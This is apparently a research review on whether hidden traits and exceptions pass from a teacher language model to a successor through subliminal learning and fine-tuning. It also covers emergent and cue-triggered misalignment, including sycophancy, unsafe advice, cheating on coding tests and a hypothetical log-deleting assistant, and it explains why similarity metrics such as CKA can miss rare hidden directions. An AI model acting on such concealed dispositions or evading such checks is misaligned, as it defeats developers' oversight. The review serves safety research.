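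The log-deleting assistant's exception may leave no such evidence. If it is part of a general reluctance to destroy things, a student might pick it up, much as Ojha and colleagues' student learned to read coloured digits. But if it depends narrowly on the mention of an investigation, the student might lose it, as Bao's student lost the multiple-choice format despite keeping much of its teacher's network. Bao could recover much of that loss because the exam had revealed it and the teacher could supply thousands of answers in the right format, but there would be no such exam for an exception that nobody knows about.

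## Traits passed on through unrelated data: how much depends on a shared base model?

An exception that nobody knows about might still reach a student through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, even lists of numbers. If this worked between any two models, a successor might inherit dispositions that its developers never thought to cover in the prompts. The first experiments suggested that teacher and student must share a base model. Later experiments found some transfer without one, so the question is now how much weaker the effect is in those cases.

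### The procedure

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment, which has five steps.

1. Give a teacher a trait. The researchers take a chat model and add a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages), such as "You love owls."
2. Let the teacher write numbers. Each request supplies a few numbers and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each.
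3. Filter the replies. The researchers discard any reply that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student. The student is the same chat model without the system prompt, and it learns by ordinary fine-tuning to continue the lists as the teacher did.
5. Test for the trait. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 20 times each, and count the answers that name the owl.

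Researchers compare the result with the untrained model, and often with a control student trained on numbers generated by a model without the trait. Students that pick up a preference for an animal also tend to mention it in short stories and in answers to everyday questions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, an image generator that used such a student to interpret its prompts drew the student's favourite animal more often than it did with the original model.

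### The original finding

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, reported that it largely failed between different base models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, give the example of a preference for owls that did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In small image networks, according to Brockers and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues achieved transfer across architectures only by first distilling the student from the teacher. These results and the one-step theorem, which assumes shared starting weights, made a shared start look necessary.

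But GPT-4.1 and Qwen differ in almost every way, so when a trait fails to pass between them, we can't tell which difference is responsible. The training settings could also be the cause, since a trait may pass under some settings and not others.

### Which parts of "the same model" matter?

Tang and colleagues addressed both problems in October 2026 by changing one property at a time and trying many training settings. They used base models, which complete text rather than answer questions. Each teacher learned its trait from 50 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the", each followed by the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and students trained on 10,000 of these continuations. The researchers measured the average probability that a student gave to the animal as the next word in 50 new phrases.

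Each pair of models also had control students trained on numbers from the unmodified base model. A run counted as a success only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student for that pair and animal did. In the table, gains are in percentage points over the matching control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Median gain in those runs, dogs only |
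|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 49.0 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | – |
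| OLMo, same random start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | – |
| OLMo, different random start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | – |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | – |

Transfer occurred in every row more often than chance would explain. For Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs beat every control. The researchers estimated that if the trait made no difference, there would be only a one-in-twenty chance of that share exceeding about 4%. So transfer does not strictly require a shared random start or the same data, size or architecture.

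The medians need careful reading because they exclude all failed runs. For dogs only, the median falls from 49.0 points for the same model to 10.4 for a shared random start, 5.6 when both start and data order differ, and 2.5 across architectures. The overall median instead rises from 0.8 to 2.5 points when the architecture changes too, but the 0.8 combines four animals while the 2.5 comes from dogs alone, and a preference for dogs passes more easily than most.

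A gain of a few points is still noticeable, because the small Pythia models gave these animals a probability of only about 0.1% to 1.2% before training. A few runs gained far more than the median, with a maximum of 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither random start nor data order, and 19 points between Pythia and OLMo.

The size of the gap also depends on when training stops. In Pythia, transfer within the same model usually peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the numbers and then declined, while transfer between different models was still rising after 20. Training for that long made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference, so the damage alone can't explain the trait. But developers would normally stop much earlier, when a shared base gives a larger advantage.

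### Soft labels narrow the gap

Tang and colleagues also ran a soft-label version, in which the teachers learned their preference from several thousand invented documents that mentioned in passing, for instance, how much people love bears. The students trained on their own continuations of ordinary text, after the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal.

Among the small Pythia models, every student ended with a stronger preference than its control, but students that shared a base with their teacher did not consistently gain more than the others. The researchers then tried 30 pairings of different models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen families, all with compatible token vocabularies. The student picked up its teacher's preference for bears in 26 pairings, and in 13 it gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base.

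This is weaker evidence against the importance of a shared base than it seems, because soft labels reveal much more than numbers do. Even in a text that never mentions bears, the teacher may give "bear" a raised probability at many points, which the student learns to copy. In one test, words related to the teacher's favourite animal appeared among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as they did among the unmodified model's.

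Tang and colleagues therefore excluded 43 spellings of animal names from the training signal, in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. When teacher and student were both built on Pythia-160M, transfer dropped sharply but did not disappear. When the student was the larger Pythia-410M, almost nothing transferred. This comparison covers only one pair of different models, but it suggests that much of the soft-label transfer between different models is just the student copying a visible habit. The less visible transfer still seems to benefit from a shared base model.

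The soft-label results also show that transfer depends on more than similarity. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. If only similarity mattered, transfer would be equally strong in both directions.

Tang and colleagues studied this asymmetry by pairing versions of the same model saved at different stages of pretraining, this time with numbers as the training data. They explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer by multiplying a factor for the teacher by a factor for the student and correcting for how close the two stages were. Some versions were good teachers but poor students. When transfer fails between two models, the student may therefore be poor at picking up traits from any teacher, including one built on its own base.

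### Two tests with larger models

Feng and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in November 2026. They told a Qwen model in its system prompt to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained two students on them with the same settings. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

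The transfer may be weak because Llama is a poor student in general, but the evidence on this conflicts. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, the same Llama model reached a preference of almost 100% after training on its own numbers, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. If the first result is right, the weak transfer is more likely due to the change of base model.

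Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill instead of a preference in October 2026. They trained a Qwen teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student with the same base model reached 59.8% after training on these answers. In a similar setup, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

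The researchers also trained a student built on Nemotron, an Nvidia model, on answers from a Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. This is only one pair of models, but the student gained almost nothing from a teacher with a different base.

Subliminal learning can therefore work without a shared base model. But when a trait passes through a teacher's text, using a different base model for the student usually reduces the effect from tens of percentage points to a few, and sometimes to nothing. Training on soft labels can recover much of the lost effect, at least for a preference that shows in the teacher's probabilities.

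### Why the numbers usually mean more to the same model

A preference for cats has no obvious connection with lists of numbers, so something inside the model must link them. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the link is mostly a single direction in the model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text. The instruction to love cats shifts these activations, and adding the average shift directly, as a "steering vector", has much the same effect without the instruction.

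Several experiments support this account. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, hardly any of the trait passed to the student. When they added the direction without giving the instruction, the trait did pass. The student's activations also shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference.

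This also explains why another model tends to learn less from the same numbers. The researchers extracted directions for ten traits from a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Adding a trait's direction to Qwen made it better at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote when it had that trait. Adding OLMo's own direction for the same trait to OLMo made it worse at predicting those numbers. Training an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers therefore doesn't push OLMo toward its own direction for the cat trait.

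The link between numbers and animals may depend on accidental features of a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened transfer if numbers and animals were connected by meaning. Models trained separately generally don't share these accidental features the way models that begin as copies do.

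A small share of the numbers in the training data may be responsible for the transfer. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces it to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

### What different models can still share

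Traits sometimes pass between models with different bases, so something must connect those models. The clearest example comes from Brockers and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits. Each of their networks computes 256 internal numbers, z, from a picture. One output layer, C, turns z into scores for the ten digits, and another, A, turns z into auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits through C. The student then trains only on random noise, learning to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs.

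Suppose that teacher and student have the same A but unrelated hidden layers. If the student matches the teacher's auxiliary outputs, then

A(z_student − z_teacher) = 0

Matching one auxiliary output fixes only one combination of the student's 256 internal numbers, while matching 256 independent outputs forces all 256 to equal the teacher's. If this match extends from noise to digits, and the student also has a C that fits the teacher's, it will recognize digits as the teacher does.

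The experiments supported this reasoning. With enough auxiliary outputs, students learned to recognize digits even when the researchers had replaced their hidden layers with random ones. Transfer also occurred when the researchers added or removed a layer, or switched from a fully connected network to a convolutional one. But when they randomized C in the student, its accuracy stayed at chance. The student's internal numbers might still have resembled the teacher's, but the output layer could no longer turn them into correct digits.

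Separately trained language models don't have identical output layers, but Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that those layers can be similar enough. A language model stores a list of numbers w for each token and gives the token a score of w · h, where h is the model's internal summary of the text so far. If training changes h by Δh, the score of "seven" changes by

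w_seven · Δh

Suppose a teacher gives "seven" a raised probability, and its student learns from all the teacher's other probabilities. The teacher also gives "eight" and "nine" slightly raised probabilities. To copy these, the student shifts h towards w_eight and w_nine. Because w_seven points in much the same direction, the score of "seven" rises too.

In Madl's experiments with Pythia-410M, this raised the probability of the excluded token from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. When Madl edited w_seven to remove what it had in common with its neighbours, the probability fell below 0.001. An edit of the same size in random directions had no effect.

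Models trained separately on similar text develop many of the same connections between tokens. Madl compared Pythia with RedPajama-3B, a larger model that another group trained independently. For twelve test tokens, the two models' lists of nearest neighbours had an overlap equivalent to sharing about 32 tokens out of 40. A RedPajama student of a Pythia teacher reached an average probability of 0.58 for the excluded token, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. The trait also passed to an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. However, all these models used the same token vocabulary.

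This result fits with Tang and colleagues' findings from removing animal names. Madl excluded a single token but kept its neighbours, and the trait passed at full strength to a different base. With a shared base, also excluding the 100 nearest neighbours reduced the probability from 0.49 to 0.03. Tang and colleagues excluded ten animals at once, and almost none of the preference passed to the different model. Both results suggest that soft labels carry a preference between different models mainly through related words. Madl found that the same connections had an effect when students learned a favourite digit from number lists, but it was small, at a probability of about 0.017. Token geometry therefore explains much less about how a list of numbers could pass on a preference for owls.

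How often the teacher writes each number may also carry the trait. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in a biased teacher's lists, then made artificial lists by drawing every number at random according to those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt. In Pythia, the artificial lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer when teacher and student shared a base. In OLMo they produced only 5–36%, and earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A student of any architecture can learn these frequencies, but it will acquire the preference only if its own weights connect those numbers with the same animal.

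### Is the effect an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each large table of weights, W, and learns a small correction to it:

W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α scales the correction. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

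Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a product of low-rank fine-tuning. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for a preference for eagles, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. If they were right, we could learn little from the effect about models whose developers train all the weights.

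Feng and colleagues traced the weak results at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

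Full fine-tuning also worked once there was enough data. With 500,000 different sequences, fully fine-tuned students and students at every rank acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective. After 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed a weaker preference than two passes through 25,800 sequences produced. Feng and colleagues also found that ordinary gradient descent can transmit the trait with enough different examples and a large learning rate, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether Adam is needed. Tang and colleagues independently observed transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning.

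So low-rank fine-tuning isn't necessary for transfer, though Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning transmits little from a dataset of the usual size. Feng and colleagues suggest that a low rank favours simple solutions, such as a general shift towards cats, which helps predict all the teacher's numbers. A student with more freedom can instead memorize individual lists. Adding new lists makes this harder, which would explain why more data helps. Feng and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that penalizing large weight changes also strengthened transfer.

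Two students with the same base model, architecture and training data can still differ greatly in whether they acquire the teacher's trait, because one training method restricts changes to the weights more than another. These results complicate the claim that similar models will agree.

### From a favourite animal to a rare exception

A favourite animal is an average tendency that a model can express in answer to many questions. A teacher and student could both name the cat 80% of the time and disagree about everything else. The student also may not acquire the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can gain a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

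Even a strongly transmitted preference can be hard to detect without the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the 8.9% baseline. A developer who tested only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait had not been passed on.

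Dubiński and colleagues tested a conditional habit, which is closer to the case of the log-deleting assistant. They fine-tuned three Qwen teachers to answer in French when a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote number sequences, and students with the same base model learned from the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 of these sequences. Although the sequences contained no names and no French, the students answered in French on 23.5% of questions with women's names from the teachers' training, and never on questions with men's names or no name. For women's names that the teachers had not seen in training, the figure was 20.2%.

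This is the best evidence in the research on subliminal learning that a student can pick up an exception its prompts never trigger. But the exception was only about a quarter as strong in the students. The teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time, while individual students did so between 15% and 38.8% of the time. The setup also favoured transfer, because the researchers kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and trained only the attention layers. A student that learned from the teacher's text alone needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%.

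Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, and the student did not pick up the teacher's habit at any learning rate they tried. It matched the teacher's probabilities on the number sequences as closely as the low-rank students, which had learned the habit. However, they ran full fine-tuning only once at each setting.

Conditional habits may also depend more on a shared base than preferences do. Madl trained teachers to agree with users' claims even when the claims were false, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities with words such as "yes" and "right" excluded. The students acquired about 63% of the teachers' effect. Excluding the nearest neighbours of those words as well only reduced this to 59%, so the habit was not transmitted mainly through token geometry. The habit persisted when Madl combined a student's inner layers with the original model's output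 layer, but not in the reverse combination. Separately trained models differ more in their inner layers than in how they relate similar words, so such a habit should transfer less easily between bases. This experiment did not test that, because the students all shared a base with their teachers.

Such transfer also requires the habit to affect the teacher's outputs on the prompts, at least slightly. Fine-tuning the French-speaking teachers evidently changed the probabilities they gave to numbers. If the log-deleting assistant learned its exception through a similar short round of fine-tuning, its unrelated answers may contain traces of the exception, and a student with the same base model might learn part of it from them. A successor with a different base model would be trained on the same traces, but in its weights they might have no connection with investigations.

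## Fine-tuning different model families on the same data: do traits spread alike?

A successor with a different base model is more likely to acquire a disposition if its training data show that disposition openly. The examples still cover only some situations, so it matters whether different models extend them to new situations in the same way. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning several models on the same answers in one field and then asking them about other fields. This is like training several students on one teacher's hard labels, except that the experiments compare the students with one another rather than with the teacher.

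Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the original case, in which other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about topics unrelated to code.

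### Five models and two traits

The most direct evidence for the reply comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* by Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (November 2026). They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5, along with Llama 3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba, which is a state-space model rather than a transformer. Each model learned one of two traits from examples in a single field. The first trait was giving unsafe advice, about either medicine or extreme sports. One example answer tells a beginner skateboarder to start with stairs and skip the protective gear. The second was sycophancy, here meaning uncritical agreement with the user, about either law or medicine.

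The researchers then tested the models in the training field and in others. For unsafe advice, the other fields included cooking, home repair and cybersecurity, and for sycophancy they included finance. Another language model judged the answers. The researchers also varied the training settings widely, so some models hardly learned the trait and others showed it in nearly every answer in the training field.

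To relate the rates in two fields, they used the probit transform. Picture a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 80% is 0.84, and that of 10% is −1.28. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate in the training field and p_out the rate in another field. The slope β measures how much the trait increases in the other field for a given increase in the training field. Since 0% and 100% have no finite probit, the researchers counted k unsafe answers out of n as a rate of (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

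Suppose β is 0.6, a typical value of those they found for predicting home repair from medicine, and α is −0.5, a value chosen here for illustration. A model that gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions has a medical probit of 0.84. Its predicted probit for home repair is −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0, which means 50% of its answers would be unsafe. If the medical rate were 98%, the predicted rate for home repair would be 77%.

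### How well one line fits every model

In the main analysis, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.9) in each of 14 pairs of fields. Falcon Mamba usually fell near the same line as the transformers, which is encouraging for a successor with a new design.

However, some of that fit comes from the wide range of training settings. Stronger training raises the rates in both fields, which would give a good fit even if the models differed somewhat. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for each.

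In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning that the line predicted the left-out model's rates less accurately than their average would have. The lowest R² was −6.81, for OLMo-3 trained on sports and tested on cooking. The typical error there was only 14 points, but OLMo-3's rates varied so little that even this error made R² very low.

OLMo-3 also differed from the others when it trained on sports and answered medical questions. Its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Suppose two models give unsafe medical answers 10% of the time when half their sports answers are unsafe. If the unsafe sports rate rises to 90%, a slope of 0.16 predicts an unsafe medical rate of 14%, and a slope of 0.5 predicts 26%.

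The better result for sycophancy is less informative than it looks. Models that learned to agree with users about law did so at nearly the same rate in every other field, so the line was close to p_out = p_in. The models behave alike here because they all apply the habit almost everywhere, so the result doesn't test whether they would draw the same distinctions between situations, as they would need to do to generalize a narrow exception in the same way.

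The rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared two sets of instructions on the same answers, the judge labelled 25.4% unsafe with one set and 4.3% with the other. The straight-line relationship held with both. The study used only one seed, so we can't tell how much of OLMo-3's difference comes from the model and how much from the particular run.

### Changing which layers learn

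A trait can spread more or less widely in the same model depending on which layers the training changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers, the slope from medicine to home repair was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of fields for unsafe advice, but the choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy.

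The researchers also compared early-layer and late-layer training in runs that had reached almost the same rate in the training field. Where that rate was at least 50%, training the late layers led to a lower rate in the other field in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. Changing the rank of low-rank fine-tuning or the strength of weight decay barely affected the slope. A successor's developers would therefore need to consider how they train it as well as which model they start from.

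### The same data can affect models very differently

A shared line relates a trait's rate in one field to its rate in another. Even when models share a line, one may learn the trait much more strongly than another from the same data.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models from four families on insecure code, with two seeds each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both seeds. Three others met it with only one seed.

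In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. They scored each behaviour by dividing the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Qwen3.8-27B's low score may be due to how the training method interacted with its architecture. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model uses a state-space design to combine information from different tokens, and the low-rank fine-tuning left those parts unchanged. Ministral's high score may also be partly an artifact, because the model lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability.

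The form of the training data matters as well. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Across the datasets and models they tested, the code form reduced misalignment by about half on average. The unsafe-advice fields in the study of five models all shared the advice form, which may have made it easier for the trait to spread among them in a regular way.

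### Shared pretraining data

Another possible reason for the common line is that all the models learned from large amounts of web text, much of it probably the same. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced internal features that cause emergent misalignment in four open models to recurring stories about villains and domination. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the study searched an open collection of web documents instead. If models learn from such stories that a character who is reckless about medicine is reckless about other things, they might generalize the trait in similar ways whatever their architecture.

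Experiments that change the pretraining data give mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that in small models trained on artificial data, the pretraining mixture affected how broadly misalignment spread from a hard task, though it made little difference for an easy one. For the hard task, the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 on a scale that adjusts for how well the model learned the bad behaviour itself.

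A successor would probably learn from much of the same web text as its teacher, so this explanation does not weaken the reply in ordinary cases. It does limit how far the results extend, because web text is full of reckless and flattering characters but may contain little about whether an assistant that deletes logs on request should stop when it hears of an investigation.

### Equal rates, different misbehaviour

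The probit line describes average rates, and two models can have the same average rate while failing on different prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues tested home repair with 396 prompts, so a model with a 10% rate gives about 40 unsafe answers. If two such models failed independently, they would both fail on only about four prompts.

Domingues and colleagues checked whether models with equal overall rates of misaligned answers misbehave in the same ways. They gave all 104 fine-tuned models eight standard questions and found 1,317 pairs with identical rates. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. Deception most often showed the largest difference. The average of the eight scores differed much less, by a median of 0.041.

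Most of these pairs had different training data, different base models or both, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the model family. The data alone may explain much of the result. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 121 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model and 92 of one Gemma model. In many categories of misbehaviour, versions of the same model differed from one another by more than the average change from the original.

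### Misalignment that needs a cue

Two models can also look equally safe until a prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes that was 80% harmless and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

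In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Both models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added a note saying the user was preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. The models differed even though they came from the same developer and had trained on the same data, and the difference did not show up on the standard questions.

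Even copies of one model can differ in this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using ten different seeds. The training prompts included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This largely kept nine of the ten resulting models from identifying as Hitler when they had no such instruction. But when the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

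The training data in these experiments deliberately included harmful examples, so the results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning creates such cues. But if such a cue exists and nobody has thought of it, the probit line doesn't help, because fitting the line requires prompts that contain the cue.

### Predicting the spread from the base model

If a base model's representations determine where a trait will spread, two models that represent prompts similarly should show the trait on similar prompts after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested the first part of this idea in August 2026 by measuring how far the base model's activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more misaligned on prompts closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations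 of model and dataset, which included models from several families.

That figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, since Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations from before fine-tuning to predict the scores of individual questions, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variance. They also point out that the starting model does not determine everything, because fine-tuning it on different harmful datasets gave different patterns of scores.

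The effects of small changes to a prompt are even harder to predict. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, which leaves its meaning almost unchanged, could move the misalignment score by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale. Distance from the training data did not reliably predict these shifts. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores on other prompts predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but researchers can fit it only after training the model and observing its behaviour.

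A model's representations also help predict whether a trait will stay tied to the instruction under which the model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 versions of a Qwen and a Llama model on behaviours such as mentioning goblins in every answer, each under one of 15 system prompts. A behaviour usually spread to other system prompts if the training prompt produced activations close to the model's default, and tended to stay confined to the training prompt if the activations were more distant. The correlation between distance and confinement was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so both families followed the same general pattern.

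But earlier training can change the outcome. Zhao and colleagues first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond the same way under a "playful" system prompt as it does by default. They then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt. Without the first stage, the cheating rate was 18.5 points higher under the playful prompt than under others. The first stage eliminated this difference. Two models could therefore learn the same behaviour from the same examples but differ in whether they confine it to one context, depending on their earlier training.

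## Measures of internal similarity and what they miss

If a base model's activations help predict where a trait will spread, developers might compare the internals of a teacher and student as well as their responses to individual prompts. They would not then have to guess which rare situations matter. Models that represent inputs in much the same way might also treat unfamiliar inputs alike, though how far we can expect this depends on what the comparison measures.

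### Comparing networks with different neurons

Neuron 5 in one network has no particular connection with neuron 5 in another, and the two networks may not even have the same number of neurons. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges a common set of inputs. Suppose two networks process the same n inputs. Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron in one layer of the first network, and let Y be the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's average (centering), linear CKA is

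CKA = ||XᵀY||² / (||XᵀX|| ||YᵀY||)

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

In this formula, XXᵀ is an n by n table of how similar the first network's activations are for each pair of inputs, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as a long list of numbers. If both networks place "delete the logs" near "erase the logs" and far from a question about the weather, the tables will be alike, even if different neurons are responsible. Reordering the neurons, rotating the axes or multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

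*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA and found that, unlike several older measures, it revealed consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random initializations.

### What a score of 0.9999 can hide

Suppose each network's layer varies along two directions. Both networks share one direction, with variance 1. Each also has a second direction with variance 0.01, and these are unrelated, both to each other and to the shared direction. Per input, XᵀX and YᵀY then have the entries 1 and 0.01 on the diagonal, while XᵀY has only a single 1. So

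CKA = 1² / (1² + 0.01²) = 1 / 1.0001 ≈ 0.9999

If the second directions had been identical, the score would have been 1. Replacing one of them with a completely unrelated direction lowers the score by 0.0001, because the formula squares the variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that, in general, the effect of changing one principal component (a main direction of variation) on CKA depends on the square of its variance.

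A direction with little variance can still control the output, so two networks could have a CKA of 0.9999 and give unrelated answers. If the next layer multiplies the second direction by 10 and the shared direction by 1, both directions contribute the same amount of variation to the output.

The log-deleting assistant is a more extreme case. Suppose the teacher has a direction whose value is 1 when a request relates to an open investigation and 0 otherwise. If one request in ten million does, the variance is about 0.0000001. A student that lacks this direction but shares another with variance 1 would score only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ lower for lacking it. If the sample contained no such request, the student's score would not drop at all.

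In real networks, a few directions can account for most of the variance. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) examined four transformers from different developers and found that two directions accounted for 98–99.8% of the variance in their middle layers. CKA scores for such layers would depend almost entirely on those two directions.

CKA can also understate similarity. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function even as their CKA tends to zero. So a low score doesn't show that two models behave differently either.

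### Matching neighbours and features

Nearest-neighbour matching ignores the size of the variances. For each input, it finds the k inputs closest to it in each network and calculates the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. The score is the average share over all n inputs. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1).

Gabriel and colleagues used k = 1, so their score is the share of texts for which two models have the same nearest neighbour. They compared the four transformers with one another and with Mamba, the state-space model, on 160 short texts. In the final layer, pairs of transformers scored 0.388 on average and pairs that included Mamba scored 0.230. Chance would give 0.006. On a second set of texts, the scores were 0.474 and 0.306. Both kinds of pair therefore agreed far more often than chance, but even two transformers usually disagreed about which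 text was closest.

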